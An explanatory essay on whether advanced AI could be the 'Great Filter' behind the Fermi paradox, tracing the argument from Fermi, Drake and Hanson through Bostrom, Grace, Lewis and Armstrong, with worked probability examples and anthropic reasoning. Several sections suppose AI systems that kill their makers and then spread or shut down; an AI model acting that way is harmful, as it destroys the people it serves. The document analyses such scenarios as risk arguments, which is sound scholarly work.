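# Does advanced AI explain why we have found no alien civilisations? The argument, its critics and its use in the case for AI regulation

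## The silent sky and the idea of a Great Filter, 1950–2008

Astronomers have searched for other technological civilisations for more than sixty years and have found no sign of one. Some writers now argue that this is because civilisations build advanced AI and it destroys them. They conclude that humanity should regulate AI quickly to avoid the same fate. In a 2024 paper, for example, Michael Garrett suggests that AI brings down almost all technical civilisations, and that they stay detectable for only a century or two.

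Most parts of this argument are older than the current worry about AI. The puzzle dates from 1950, and during the Cold War it became common to explain it by supposing that civilisations destroy themselves. The idea that the silence (the failure so far to detect any extraterrestrial technology) is a warning about our own future comes from a 1990s essay.

### Fermi's question and Hart's answer

Over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked three companions where everybody was, and they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) collects what the three remembered. One of them, Herbert York, recalled that Fermi then made rough calculations (how many Earthlike planets there are, how likely life is, how long high technology lasts) and concluded that visitors should have come here long ago and many times.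 York also remembered, hazily, that Fermi suggested why they had not. Interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the trouble, or technological civilisation might not last long enough to achieve it.

The tension between the many places where civilisations could have arisen and the absence of any sign of them is now called the Fermi paradox. Fermi published nothing about it. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the phrase to 1977 and argues that it credits Fermi with somebody else's argument, since Fermi doubted only that anyone could travel between the stars. Gray is persuasive about the name. But Gray's quotation from York has an ellipsis in place of the remark about visitors coming many times over, and that remark sounds much like the paradox.

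Gray credits the argument itself to Michael Hart, who wrote in 1975 that intelligent beings elsewhere in the galaxy would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised it, as we have colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, Hart concluded that they do not exist. He considered and rejected four other explanations: travel might be infeasible, aliens might choose to stay away, they might not have had time to arrive, or they might have come and gone. Intelligent machines first entered the debate in 1980, when Frank Tipler put them in place of Hart's colonists as a reason to expect visitors. He argued that a self-replicating device of roughly human intelligence, sent out on present-day rockets, could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age of about ten billion years.

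Hart added that a large radio search would probably waste time and money. In 1981 Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he stopped NASA's programme in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Gray objects that the argument depends on four unproved assumptions all being true: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that colonisation would then last for millions or billions of years.

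The strength of this evidence also depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked. A technosignature is any observable sign of technology. Radio signals and visiting probes are the familiar kinds, and *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) adds industrial gases such as chlorofluorocarbons in a planet's atmosphere and the infrared glow of waste heat from very large structures. Radio searches have been limited. By Gray's count, they had covered 0.3 gigahertz across much of the sky and 2 gigahertz for some 800 stars, out of the window from 1 to 10 gigahertz that is open to telescopes on the ground. It is much more certain that nobody has taken Jupiter apart or rebuilt the nearby stars, and the rest of the argument relies mainly on that observation.

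### The Drake equation and its last factor

The radio astronomer Frank Drake supplied the other ingredient at a conference in November 1961. The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilisations exist in our galaxy at one time:

N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, Sagan (1963) considered each factor in turn and broadly agreed with that conference.

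| Factor | Meaning | Sagan's value | Basis today |
|---|---|---|---|
| R∗ | stars formed per year in the galaxy | 10 | measurement |
| fp | fraction of stars with planets | 1 | measurement |
| ne | planets per system suited to life | 1 | measurement, roughly |
| fl | fraction of those on which life begins | 1 | guess |
| fi | fraction of those that produce intelligence | 0.1 | guess |
| fc | fraction of those that produce advanced technology | 0.1 | guess |
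| L | years a civilisation stays detectable | 10 million | guess |

In 1961 only the first factor had any basis in observation. Surveys of planets around other stars have since determined the next two, as *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013) recounts, but the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts is still entirely unconstrained.

Sagan's first six factors multiply to one tenth, so N is a tenth of L. *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) reports that Drake's own factors multiplied to about one, which gave 10,000 civilisations with L at 10,000 years. Once an author has chosen generous values for the biology, the answer therefore depends on L, and so on how civilisations end. Sagan considered two extremes. If civilisations destroy themselves within a century of learning to communicate, the galaxy holds fewer than ten. If they avoid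 destroying themselves and last more than a hundred million years, it holds more than ten million. Sagan supposed that at least a few per cent survive, and took an average lifetime of ten million years, which gives a million civilisations.

Because the estimate depends on the average lifetime of a civilisation, self-destruction can explain an empty sky only if it is very nearly universal. Suppose that 99 civilisations in every 100 destroy themselves within a century and the last one lasts a hundred million years. The mean lifetime is then about a million years, and Sagan's other factors give 100,000 civilisations in the galaxy today. To get the number below ten, the survivors have to be rarer than about one in a million.

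Many of the early writers were nonetheless gloomy, because they worked under the threat of nuclear war. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) lists Sebastian von Hoerner, John Billingham and Barney Oliver among those who thought that as many as 99% of civilisations would destroy themselves before making contact. Von Hoerner, a German astronomer who worked at Drake's observatory, also considered less violent endings. His 1961 article in *Science* put the average life of a technological civilisation at about 6,500 years and allowed for four endings: the destruction of all life on the planet, the destruction of the intelligent species alone, physical or mental degeneration, and a loss of interest in science.

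*Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (von Hoerner, 1973) discusses nuclear war in more detail. The world's nuclear arsenals then amounted to ten tons of TNT for every person alive. Weapons systems go out of date about every seven years, and if each changeover carries a 10% chance of war, war becomes more likely than peace after 46 years (0.9 raised to the power 46/7 is about one half). Later writing about AI uses similar reasoning, in which a modest risk taken repeatedly becomes a near certainty. Yet von Hoerner's favoured explanation for why we see nobody was that civilisations stabilise themselves and turn to other interests, probably because a series of crises forces them to. The paper puts L at 100,000 years, which von Hoerner called "just a free guess".

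In *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, the standard book of the period, Shklovskii and Sagan (1966) described themselves as cautious optimists and estimated that between 50,000 and a million civilisations were substantially more advanced than ours. Iosif Shklovskii, a Soviet astronomer, later gave up on SETI because he had come to believe that civilisations promptly destroy themselves.

So L came to include an assumption of self-destruction that no observation supported, and the suspected cause has changed over time. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) lists nuclear war, biological war and climate change among the fears that authors have tied to L, and notes that the practice is as old as the equation. *Galactic Civilizations* (2023), a review of the subject on the interstellar-research blog Centauri Dreams, lists runaway AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics.

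A second difficulty with reading L as a lifespan is that it counts years of detectability, and a civilisation can go quiet without dying, for instance by giving up powerful radio transmitters, as *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014) points out. A device or structure can also outlast its builders, which is why *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) distinguishes the lifetime of a technosignature from that of its makers. A civilisation might also collapse and recover many times. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) considers such histories and finds that a galaxy full of these civilisations would be largely silent, since most would be in a quiet period at any given moment. That could explain the absence of radio signals, but it does much less to explain the absence of colonists, because a civilisation would need only one good period to send them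 out.

### Hanson's chain of steps

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asks what the absence of alien colonists implies about us. He sets out a path from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. It begins with the right kind of star system and runs through a self-reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple single cells, complex single cells, sex, many-celled life, and tool-using animals with big brains. The last two steps are humanity's present stage and an explosion of colonisation. Hanson does not claim that the list is complete.

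The chance P that a given star gets all the way along the path is the product of the chances of the separate steps, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying P by the number of stars whose colonists could have reached us by now gives the number of expansions we should expect to see. We see none, so that number cannot be much more than one. With something like a billion trillion stars in view, P has to be extremely small. The Great Filter is whatever makes it so small, and it may be one step or several. No single step has to be nearly impossible. Hanson counts eleven possible hurdles, and if a candidate has on average a one in a hundred chance at each, the product is one in 10²², which is small enough.

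Several astronomers had suggested that any civilisation that survives its nuclear age must have lost its desire to expand, which in effect puts the whole filter down to alien customs. Hanson replies that such a rule would have to hold with extreme reliability, in every civilisation and for every faction within it, because one exception would be enough to fill the sky. Catastrophe would have to be just as reliable to explain the filter. Hanson observes that the Drake equation already includes a catastrophe, since a civilisation disappears after L years and never returns. Hanson allows that perhaps only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological ruin, but even that would leave most of the filter unexplained.

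The warning follows from the total improbability being fixed. If P is tiny, the improbability must lie somewhere along the path, either behind us or ahead of us. An early filter lies mostly before humanity's present stage, and a late filter lies mostly after it. Every discovery that makes the origin of life or of intelligence look easy means that more of the improbability must lie ahead. Hanson argues that the biologists who had spent decades showing that each step was plausible and the technological optimists who had argued that our descendants would reach the stars cannot both be right.

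The fossil record mostly cannot show which of the past steps were hard, and Hanson explains why with an example about locks. A burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The burglar nearly always fails. But in the rare cases when all five locks open in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. When the burglar succeeds within the deadline, all the hard steps take a similar time on average. We are in the position of the lucky burglar. Life's major innovations on Earth came at roughly even intervals, which fits a series of hard steps but does not show how hard each one was. Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in biology, leaving perhaps a 1% chance that humanity will neither destroy itself nor permanently ban colonisation.

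Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, put round figures on the danger. We can see more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter is at least 20 orders of magnitude deep. Improbabilities multiply, so one divides them up on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that 10% of the filter still lies ahead. A tenth of 20 orders of magnitude is two, and two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred:

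10^(−0.10 × 20) = 10⁻² = 1%

The filter is at least this deep, so humanity's chance of starting a visible expansion would be under 1%. The result depends heavily on how much of the filter is assumed to lie ahead. The chance is about 63% if 1% of the filter lies ahead, one in ten if 5% does, and one in ten billion if half does.

The 10% figure is a supposition, not an estimate from observations of the sky. In the same Overcoming Bias post, Hanson still thought it most likely that almost all of the filter was in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. Failure also doesn't have to mean extinction. A civilisation that lived contentedly on one planet for a billion years, and always stopped its would-be colonists from leaving, would count as a failure because it never expanded.

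### Bostrom's hope for a dead Mars

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider public in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom 2008) starts from the same two facts, many stars and no visitors, and makes the colonisation argument using self-replicating probes controlled by AI. At a tenth of the speed of light, such probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth, within about twenty million. Both times are short compared with the billions of years that evolution takes.

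The essay was memorable for its hope that Mars would prove lifeless. If life had begun independently on two planets around one star, it must have begun on millions across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the Great Filter. The filter would then have to come later, possibly in our own future. More complex Martian fossils would rule out more of the steps in our past, so bacteria would be bad news and vertebrate bones far worse. The argument depends on life having begun independently on Mars. Rocks travel between Mars and Earth, so microbes there could be related to our own, and as Hanson had already noted, related microbes would be little evidence of where the filter lies.

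A dead Mars would be much weaker evidence than a living one. If life starts on half of all planets like the young Mars, there was an even chance that Mars would be barren. If life starts on one such planet in ten billion, a barren Mars is almost certain. Finding Mars barren therefore favours the hypothesis that life is rare by a factor of only two, while finding life that arose there independently would favour the hypothesis that life is common by a factor of five billion. Examining more planets strengthens the evidence slowly. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that if a space telescope examined 60 habitable planets and found no life, we could conclude with 95% confidence that life exists on at most 5% of such planets. That would place a little over one of the filter's 20 orders of magnitude safely behind us.

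Bostrom argues that the emergence of intelligence on Earth, the only planet we have studied closely, is not evidence that intelligence is common or that it is rare. He attributes this to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where observers exist. Whether intelligence is common or appears on one planet in a million billion, everyone who asks the question will be living on a planet where it appeared. Philosophers dispute whether our existence is completely neutral between the two hypotheses.

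The evidence for a filter is the empty sky, and the abundance of life bears only on where the filter sits. A reader of *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008), a Centauri Dreams blog post about the essay, overlooked this distinction in calling the argument circular because it finds a filter whether life is rare or common. There is also disagreement about whether finding other civilisations would be good news. Hanson counted a radio signal as bad news, and repeated the point in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (2021). Haqq-Misra and colleagues would celebrate the discovery of many planets with technology, because it would show that civilisations can survive their dangerous early stage. Both can be right, because a galaxy full of stable civilisations that stay at home would be an encouraging sign for our survival but a discouraging one for our prospects of ever leaving home.

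Bostrom's essay matters most to the later argument about AI for its test of a late filter. The disaster has to be existential, meaning that it either wipes out a planet's intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduces what that life could become. A temporary collapse like the fall of Rome is not enough, because even a thousand delays of a thousand years each would matter little on a planet with a billion-year head start. Most existential disasters also fail the test. Asteroids and supervolcanoes, for example, strike at random, so some civilisations would escape them and spread. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations discover and whose discovery leads almost universally to existential disaster.

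"Virtually all" and "almost universally" are stricter conditions than they sound. If 99% of civilisations discovered a technology that destroyed 99% of its discoverers, and those that missed it could still spread, about 2% of all civilisations would survive. The technology would account for less than two of the 20 orders of magnitude in Hanson's figures, and something else, before or after it, would have to account for the other 18.

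Bostrom lists eight existential risks that people had discussed by 2008. One is "superintelligent general artificial intelligence with destructive goals"; others include weapons based on nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. He tests only asteroid impacts against the requirement that almost no civilisation escapes the Great Filter, and they fail it.

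## The objection that a hostile AI would be visible, 2010–2014

An AI with destructive goals meets Bostrom's test better than an asteroid does, because one can at least imagine every advanced civilisation building one. But when Hanson told his readers to allow a substantial chance of some disaster that would stop humanity from making visible use of the resources in space, he added in parentheses that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis quoted this remark and built an argument on it in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012).

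An AI that kills its makers survives them and is by assumption more capable than they were. Machines that spread through space count as expansion just as living colonists do, so a planet whose AI killed everyone and then spread to other stars has passed through the Great Filter. If civilisations usually ended that way, we should see the machines, or they would have reached the Solar System long ago and we would not be here to look. This visibility objection was more than twelve years old when *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) presented AI to the intelligence community as a possible Great Filter.

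The objection assumes that a hostile AI would probably expand beyond its own star system. Energy and raw materials help with almost any goal, so most AIs powerful enough to collect them from other star systems would have a reason to. This is open to dispute, and later writers have proposed machines that stay at home or expand quietly. The objection also assumes that we could detect the expansion. An AI that had rebuilt thousands of star systems would be hard to miss, and people who worried about hostile AI in 2010 mostly had that kind in mind.

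### Grace's two exclusions

Katja Grace, who had just finished an undergraduate thesis on the Great Filter at the Australian National University, seems to have been the first to make the point in print. Grace (2010), in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, described two kinds of existential risk that cannot account for any of the filter. (A light cone, in this use, is the whole region that something could ever reach without travelling faster than light.)

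Grace labelled one kind of disaster "too big". A disaster that destroyed everyone in the observable universe at once, or destroyed space itself, cannot have destroyed the other civilisations, because it would have destroyed us too. Her examples are the shutdown of a simulation in which we all live and the decay of the vacuum into a more stable state.

Grace labelled the other kind "not the end". Humans could die out while something else on Earth remained able to colonise space, and a superintelligent AI would presumably be better at it than we are. Humans could also survive but lose much of what they value. She put human minds copied into computers and repressive totalitarian states in this class. Such outcomes might be terrible, but they would not explain why we see no alien civilisations.

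Hanson made the same point in the Overcoming Bias post in which he warned of future filters. The post is dated one day before Grace's but credits her with the observation. Hanson wrote that if powerful unfriendly AIs were part of the filter, "we'd see the paperclips out there". The paperclips come from a standard example in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything within reach into them.

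The observation was awkward for Hanson, because unfriendly AI would have resolved a conflict in his evidence. The record of past wars and plagues suggests that events large enough to kill everybody are very unlikely, but the filter argument suggested to him that the danger ahead might be great. A danger with no smaller precedents could be great without showing up in that record, and he expected many of his readers to propose unfriendly AI. Having ruled it out, he also struck fast-spreading swarms of self-copying nanomachines ("grey goo") off Bostrom's list of risks, for the same reason. That left slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarianism that ends growth, and unfriendly aliens. He concluded that either the whole filter was in the past or some risk, on this list or not, was far worse than it seemed.

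Bostrom had already used the silence to compare risks, and Hanson's version of the comparison moved attention away from AI. Even so, writers often overlook the argument, according to *Great Filter*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, which is for people who try to do good by careful calculation. The entry cites Bostrom's inclusion of AI among the candidates as an example.

### Two beliefs that pull against each other

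Lewis posted the 2012 argument on LessWrong, a forum where many members thought AI was the greatest threat to humanity. UFAI is the forum's abbreviation for unfriendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals turn out badly for people. Lewis was addressing the worry that AI will soon surpass us in every domain and replace us as the dominant force on the planet, and that almost any AI we build will be unfriendly, even if we mean well.

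Lewis built on Grace's point by arguing that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead of us, the less confident we should be that expanding AI is the main danger, and vice versa. If the filter lies ahead, many civilisations have reached our stage and something has stopped nearly all of them. They did not produce expanding AIs, since we see none, so an expanding AI is probably not the main danger at our stage. If expanding AI is the main danger, civilisations like ours tend to produce something we would see. Since we see nothing, there can't have been many such civilisations, so the filter must be mostly behind us.

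This objection counts against the common argument that the silence shows something terrible awaits young civilisations, and that AI is the obvious candidate. It does not count against worrying about AI for other reasons, as Lewis said. If a given planet had one chance in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life then had one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, the sky would be empty and AI would still be extremely dangerous.

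Some of the people most worried about AI replied that they had always agreed. One commenter, writing as a member of the circle around the Singularity Institute, which worked on the threat from AI, said it was standard belief there that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain," the puzzle. The commenter could not recall anyone in the circle ever holding the contrary view. Another participant suggested that the misunderstanding arose because people heard that AI was the biggest risk and assumed it must therefore be the filter. A further explanation in the discussion was that critics notice an argument that would make AI look more threatening if it were sound, assume that everyone who fears AI must accept it, and think that refuting it refutes the fear.

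The exchange in the comments also showed that if the filter is ahead of us and the visibility objection rules out AI as the filter, then some danger that nobody has identified is much more likely to stop us than AI is. A commenter who accepted this inference hoped that civilisations were instead rare for some hidden reason.

### Armstrong's version

In August 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced the argument to four sentences in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. It begins from the claim that AI, once developed, could easily colonise the universe. The filter must therefore act before a civilisation can develop AI. If AI is easy to build, we might have built it already or be about to. The filter must then lie in our past, unless AI is hard to build.

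This argument depends on what the AI can do, not on whether it is hostile. A friendly AI that helped its makers to settle the galaxy would be just as visible as one that had killed them. The argument also implies that every sign that we are close to building such an AI makes a late filter less credible, because the filter would have less time to act.

The argument still leaves a period before superintelligence in which civilisations could die out. One commenter under the post suggested that AI might be fifty years away and that civilisations might regularly perish just before they reach it. Another replied that different civilisations would surely develop technologies in different orders, so nearly all of them would perish at that stage only if the fatal technology came directly before superintelligence everywhere. The suggested candidate was weapons run by AI.

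Other readers disputed the word "easily". They argued that if there is a Great Filter, something about the universe is surprising, and it might be that colonisation isn't feasible. In reply, commenters cited a calculation that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch forty probes at every galaxy we could ever reach. A sceptic pointed out that this is some 15 billion years of humanity's energy use. Nobody could collect that much without surrounding a star with machinery, and astronomers see no such structures.

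The sceptic's point somewhat weakens the calculation, but it does not support the idea that AI is the filter. If nothing can travel between the stars, we would see an empty sky whether AI destroyed every civilisation or none.

### An example with invented numbers

Lewis thought the silence was substantial evidence for lowering estimates of AI's share of the total risk. How much it should lower estimates of the risk from AI itself is a separate question, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

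Suppose we give a 50% chance to civilisations being rare, so that we should not expect to see any others, and a 50% chance to their being common. Suppose also that civilisations have the same usual fate everywhere, which is likely to be ours too, but that we do not know which of four fates it is. We are certain to see an empty sky if civilisations are rare, or if they are common and their usual fate involves nothing that spreads. If they are common and their usual fate involves something that spreads, the chance of an empty sky is only 1%.

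The overall chance of an empty sky is 0.505 (half of 1 plus half of 0.01) for a fate in which something spreads, and 1 for the others. Each fate's probability after we have looked at the sky is its starting probability multiplied by this chance, divided by 60.4%, the sum of these products across all fates.

| Usual fate of civilisations | Before | Chance of an empty sky | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
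| AI kills its makers and spreads | 30% | 0.505 | 15.15% | 25% |
| AI kills its makers and also ends | 5% | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| They survive and spread | 50% | 0.505 | 25.25% | 42% |
| They end or stay home for other reasons | 15% | 1 | 15% | 25% |

The silence lowers the total probability of an AI catastrophe only slightly, from 35% to about 33%. It makes the outcome in which AI kills its makers and spreads less likely, but it also makes the outcome in which civilisations survive and spread less likely by the same proportion, so the odds between the two remain three to five. The silence is therefore no evidence about whether an expanding civilisation would be run by its makers or by the machines that killed them.

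Lewis's claim about shares still holds. If we count everything in the last row as a disaster, AI's share of the disasters drops from 70% to 57%, mainly because the other disasters have become more likely.

On the same numbers, evidence for either belief lowers the probability of the other. Someone who learned for certain that civilisations are common would have to cut the probability that AI usually kills its makers and spreads from 30% to about 1%. Someone certain that AI usually does this would have to be 99% confident that civilisations are rare. Most of us know neither, so the silence mainly lowers the probability that civilisations are common, from 50% to about 17%.

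The visibility objection is therefore not a reason for calm. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a later LessWrong post, treats it as one, arguing that, unless we are unique, something must stop civilisations before they grow much further. That may be self-annihilation, but it cannot be an AI that consumes resources without limit. The post concludes that there is no good reason to worry about the usual account of AI risk. But this conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that we are not unique. If civilisations are rare enough, the empty sky is no evidence about what AI does to the ones that exist. Even in the example, someone who started out certain that civilisations are common would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe only from 35% to about 25%. Nearly all of that 25% would be the catastrophe in which the AI ends as well.

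### A catastrophe that leaves no machines

That row of the table is the main answer to the objection. An AI that destroyed its makers and then stopped working would leave a silent planet, so the silence would be evidence for it. In the example, the row started at 5%. If we swap the first two figures, giving 30% to AI that kills and ends and 5% to AI that kills and spreads, the silence raises the total probability of an AI catastrophe from 35% to 45%. The silence begins to raise the total when AI that kills and ends starts at about 8%. Whether the silence makes AI look more or less dangerous therefore depends on how often an AI catastrophe leaves nothing that can spread.

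The AI in such a catastrophe has to be able to kill everyone but unable to maintain itself. It might be a weapon that chooses its own targets, or a system that helps somebody design a plague. The machines depend on power stations, mines and chip factories, which depend on people, so they would gradually stop working once everyone was dead. A superintelligence that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain, including engineering, would soon be able to maintain itself without people.

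A superintelligence could still end itself by accident or on purpose. One commenter under Lewis's post imagined that every civilisation eventually performs an experiment that wrecks its planet in a way nobody could foresee. An AI doing physics might get to it sooner. But under Grace's "too big" exclusion, the accident has to destroy both the makers and the machines without spreading through space, since a spreading disaster would have reached us. *AI x-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi paradox*, a LessWrong post of May 2023, considers an act that ends the entire universe immediately, with no need for machines to spread. Such an act could still happen, but it cannot explain the silence of past civilisations, because the universe still exists.

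As an example of deliberate self-destruction, a commenter under Armstrong's post proposed an AI that cared only about preventing suffering and therefore destroyed all life on its planet. The reply was that such an AI would realise that life could arise elsewhere and would act to prevent it. It would have the same reason to spread as any other AI with large ambitions. To stay silent, it would have to care only about suffering on its own planet and then switch itself off.

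The catastrophe must also be permanent to meet Bostrom's test. Hanson asked in the Overcoming Bias post whether nuclear war or a pandemic would destroy all advanced life on Earth, since other primates or mammals might evolve intelligence again. He noted that human-level intelligence appeared soon after human-sized brains did, which suggests that this step was not one of the hard ones. The Earth may stay habitable for at least another 500 million years. A disaster that killed every human but spared the other mammals might therefore only cause a delay, unless the next intelligent species built the same machines and died out the same way.

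The AI must also destroy everything while its makers still live on one planet or a few close together. Hanson argued in 1998 that once an expansion has grown too large for any single disaster to destroy, only another expansion of similar ability should be able to stop it. If some colony fails, others try again. The explanation would fail if there were even one self-sufficient settlement out of the AI's reach, or one working probe that could copy itself.

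Each of these conditions is possible, but to explain the silence, all of them must hold nearly every time. Suppose that AI destroyed a hundred civilisations that had reached our stage, all close enough for us to see what became of them. We would have at least an even chance of seeing nothing only if each catastrophe had at most about a one in 145 chance of leaving machines that spread. With a million such civilisations, the limit would be about one in 1.4 million.

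This is a demanding assumption, because the AI must fall within a limited range of ability. It must be strong enough that its makers cannot survive and recover, but too weak to outlive them and spread. Nearly every civilisation would have to be destroyed by an AI in that range, even though civilisations presumably differ in their biology, their politics and the order in which they invent things. The best argument for the assumption is that lethal AI regularly arrives long before factories that can run and repair themselves. That may be true of some planets, but people who build capable AI have an obvious motive to automate their factories with it. A civilisation that did so before its AI destroyed it would leave behind machines that could keep running.

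A filter of this kind would also differ from the danger that Lewis's readers feared. It has more in common with the nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that Hanson left on his list, with AI as the trigger or the weapon, and different precautions would help. In 2010 Hanson advised building more and better refuges, because most of the remaining dangers are not intelligent enough to dig people out of them. A sealed refuge might well outlast a swarm of weapons that nobody is left to repair, but it would be little use against a superintelligence trying to kill the people inside.

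## What our own existence does to the evidence, 2010–2022

A refuge is worth building only if some of the filter still lies ahead. In March 2010 Katja Grace gave a new reason, based on the fact that we exist, to think that much of it does. Bostrom had treated our existence as no evidence of how common intelligence is. Some hypotheses about the filter allow many planets whose inhabitants would see no sign of other civilisations, while others allow very few. Whether our being on such a planet counts as evidence depends on which rule of probability we apply to ourselves.

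### Two rules for reasoning about oneself

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu borrows an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, but you haven't yet seen your room number. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

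Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in a chosen class, here the people in the rooms. Someone would wake up whichever way the coin fell, so the probability of tails stays at one half. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you instead multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers who would be in your position if it were true. Tails would put a hundred times as many people in your position, so its probability rises to 99%.

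Now you look at the door and see the number 7. If the coin had fallen tails, only one person in a hundred would be in the first ten rooms, so under SSA the probability of heads rises to 99%. Under SIA, this factor of a hundred in favour of heads cancels the earlier factor of a hundred in favour of tails, and you are back at even odds.

If we replace room numbers with birth order, SSA yields the doomsday argument, which Bailey brought into the discussion of AI in 2023. We are among the first hundred billion or so humans, which would be odd if many trillions were still to come, so they probably are not. SIA blocks this argument in the same way that it cancels the effect of seeing the room number. In *Very Bad News*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson recalled that he had considered the doomsday argument in 1998, had not believed it, and had adopted SIA instead. The post explained that SIA has a doomsday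 argument of its own.

### Grace's argument for a late filter

In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) imagined three possible worlds, each with three planets and the filter at a different point. In two of the worlds, the filter comes before life or between life and intelligence, and only one planet in each reaches our stage. In the third, it comes between intelligence and the colonisation of space, and all three planets reach our stage. Three of the five civilisations at our stage are therefore in the world with the late filter, so SIA raises the probability of a late filter from one third to three fifths.

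The effect is very large for a filter of the size Hanson proposed, at least 20 orders of magnitude. If half of the filter lies ahead, ten billion times as many civilisations reach our stage as would if all of it lay behind us, so SIA multiplies the odds of the hypothesis that half lies ahead by ten billion. Someone who had given that hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance would then favour it by ten to one. Grace used the same one-in-a-billion figure to make this point, in a passage that Xu quotes.

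Giving up SIA does not obviously weaken the case for a late filter. SSA can also favour one, because a late filter means many young civilisations and hardly any vast old ones, so a larger share of all observers would be at our stage. Grace's thesis compared three rival rules. According to its abstract, reprinted in syntheticzero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), all three make human extinction a greater risk than people otherwise think, although SSA gives different results with some parameters.

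Hanson accepted the argument at once. He wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk and was "far more eager to improve our refuges". Stuart Armstrong accepted it too, but soon changed his mind in *SIA won't doom you*. He argued that what a civilisation can infer from an empty sky depends on when it arose. One that arose two thousand years after its galaxy formed could infer nothing, while one that arose after a trillion years could infer a filter with great confidence. He concluded that we should count only the civilisations that reach our stage at about our own date. Grace replied that this restriction makes no difference if the proportions are the same at every date.

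Armstrong also objected that SIA favours large populations, and a world with an early filter can have a large population if the world is big enough. He took two worlds with early filters and two with late ones, and gave one world in each pair twice as many civilisations. SIA favoured the larger world in each pair but did not change the odds between early and late filters. Grace answered that among worlds of the same size, SIA still favours the late filter. This seems right, since there is no reason to expect universes with early filters to be bigger. Armstrong suspected that a proper analysis would still show SIA raising the chance of doom, though only slightly.

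### Why the argument does not single out AI

"Doom" is a loose word for what Grace's argument supports. The physicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord put it more exactly. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, write q for the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand between galaxies. If P(q) is the probability that we gave to each value of q beforehand, SIA changes it to

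P(q) / q

with everything rescaled to add up to one. Suppose we thought it equally likely that one civilisation in 2 expands and that one in 200 does. After the correction, we would be 99% sure of one in 200. No survey of the sky undoes this. In the model, only humanity's actually beginning such an expansion would bring the estimate back to where it started.

Olson and Ord then treat q as the product of a civilisation's chances of clearing separate hurdles, such as surviving until it has the technology and then choosing to use it. If the hurdles are independent, SIA applies the same correction to each, so we should become more pessimistic about nuclear war, engineered plagues and our descendants' interest in leaving home, as well as about AI, which counts as a hurdle only if it prevents expansion.

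Suppose, in the earlier example with four possible fates, that there are a million times as many civilisations if they are common as if they are rare. SIA then makes it practically certain that they are common, and since we see none, few of them can ever become visible from a distance.

| Usual fate of civilisations | Before | After the empty sky alone | After the empty sky and SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
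| AI kills its makers and spreads | 30% | 25% | 1% |
| AI kills its makers and also ends | 5% | 8% | 24% |
| They survive and spread | 50% | 42% | 2% |
| They end or stay home for other reasons | 15% | 25% | 72% |

The chance that nothing spreads from a planet like ours rises from 20% to 96%, which is Grace's result. But the chance of an AI catastrophe falls from 35% to about 25%, though it could rise with different starting figures. Grace's argument favours some late filter but gives no reason to think that the filter is AI.

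### Simulations and other objections to the rules

Xu wrote the post about simulations after interviewing the researcher Carl Shulman. It divides the filter into two steps, the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours and the chance that such a civilisation then expands. Suppose the two must multiply to about one in ten billion, and that before using SIA we consider every order of magnitude equally likely for the chance of producing a civilisation. SIA makes each order of magnitude ten times as probable as the one below it. About 90% of the probability then falls on the top one, where more than one star in ten has a civilisation at some point. (A sky that crowded would contradict observation in other ways, so the real shift has to stop somewhat short of this.)

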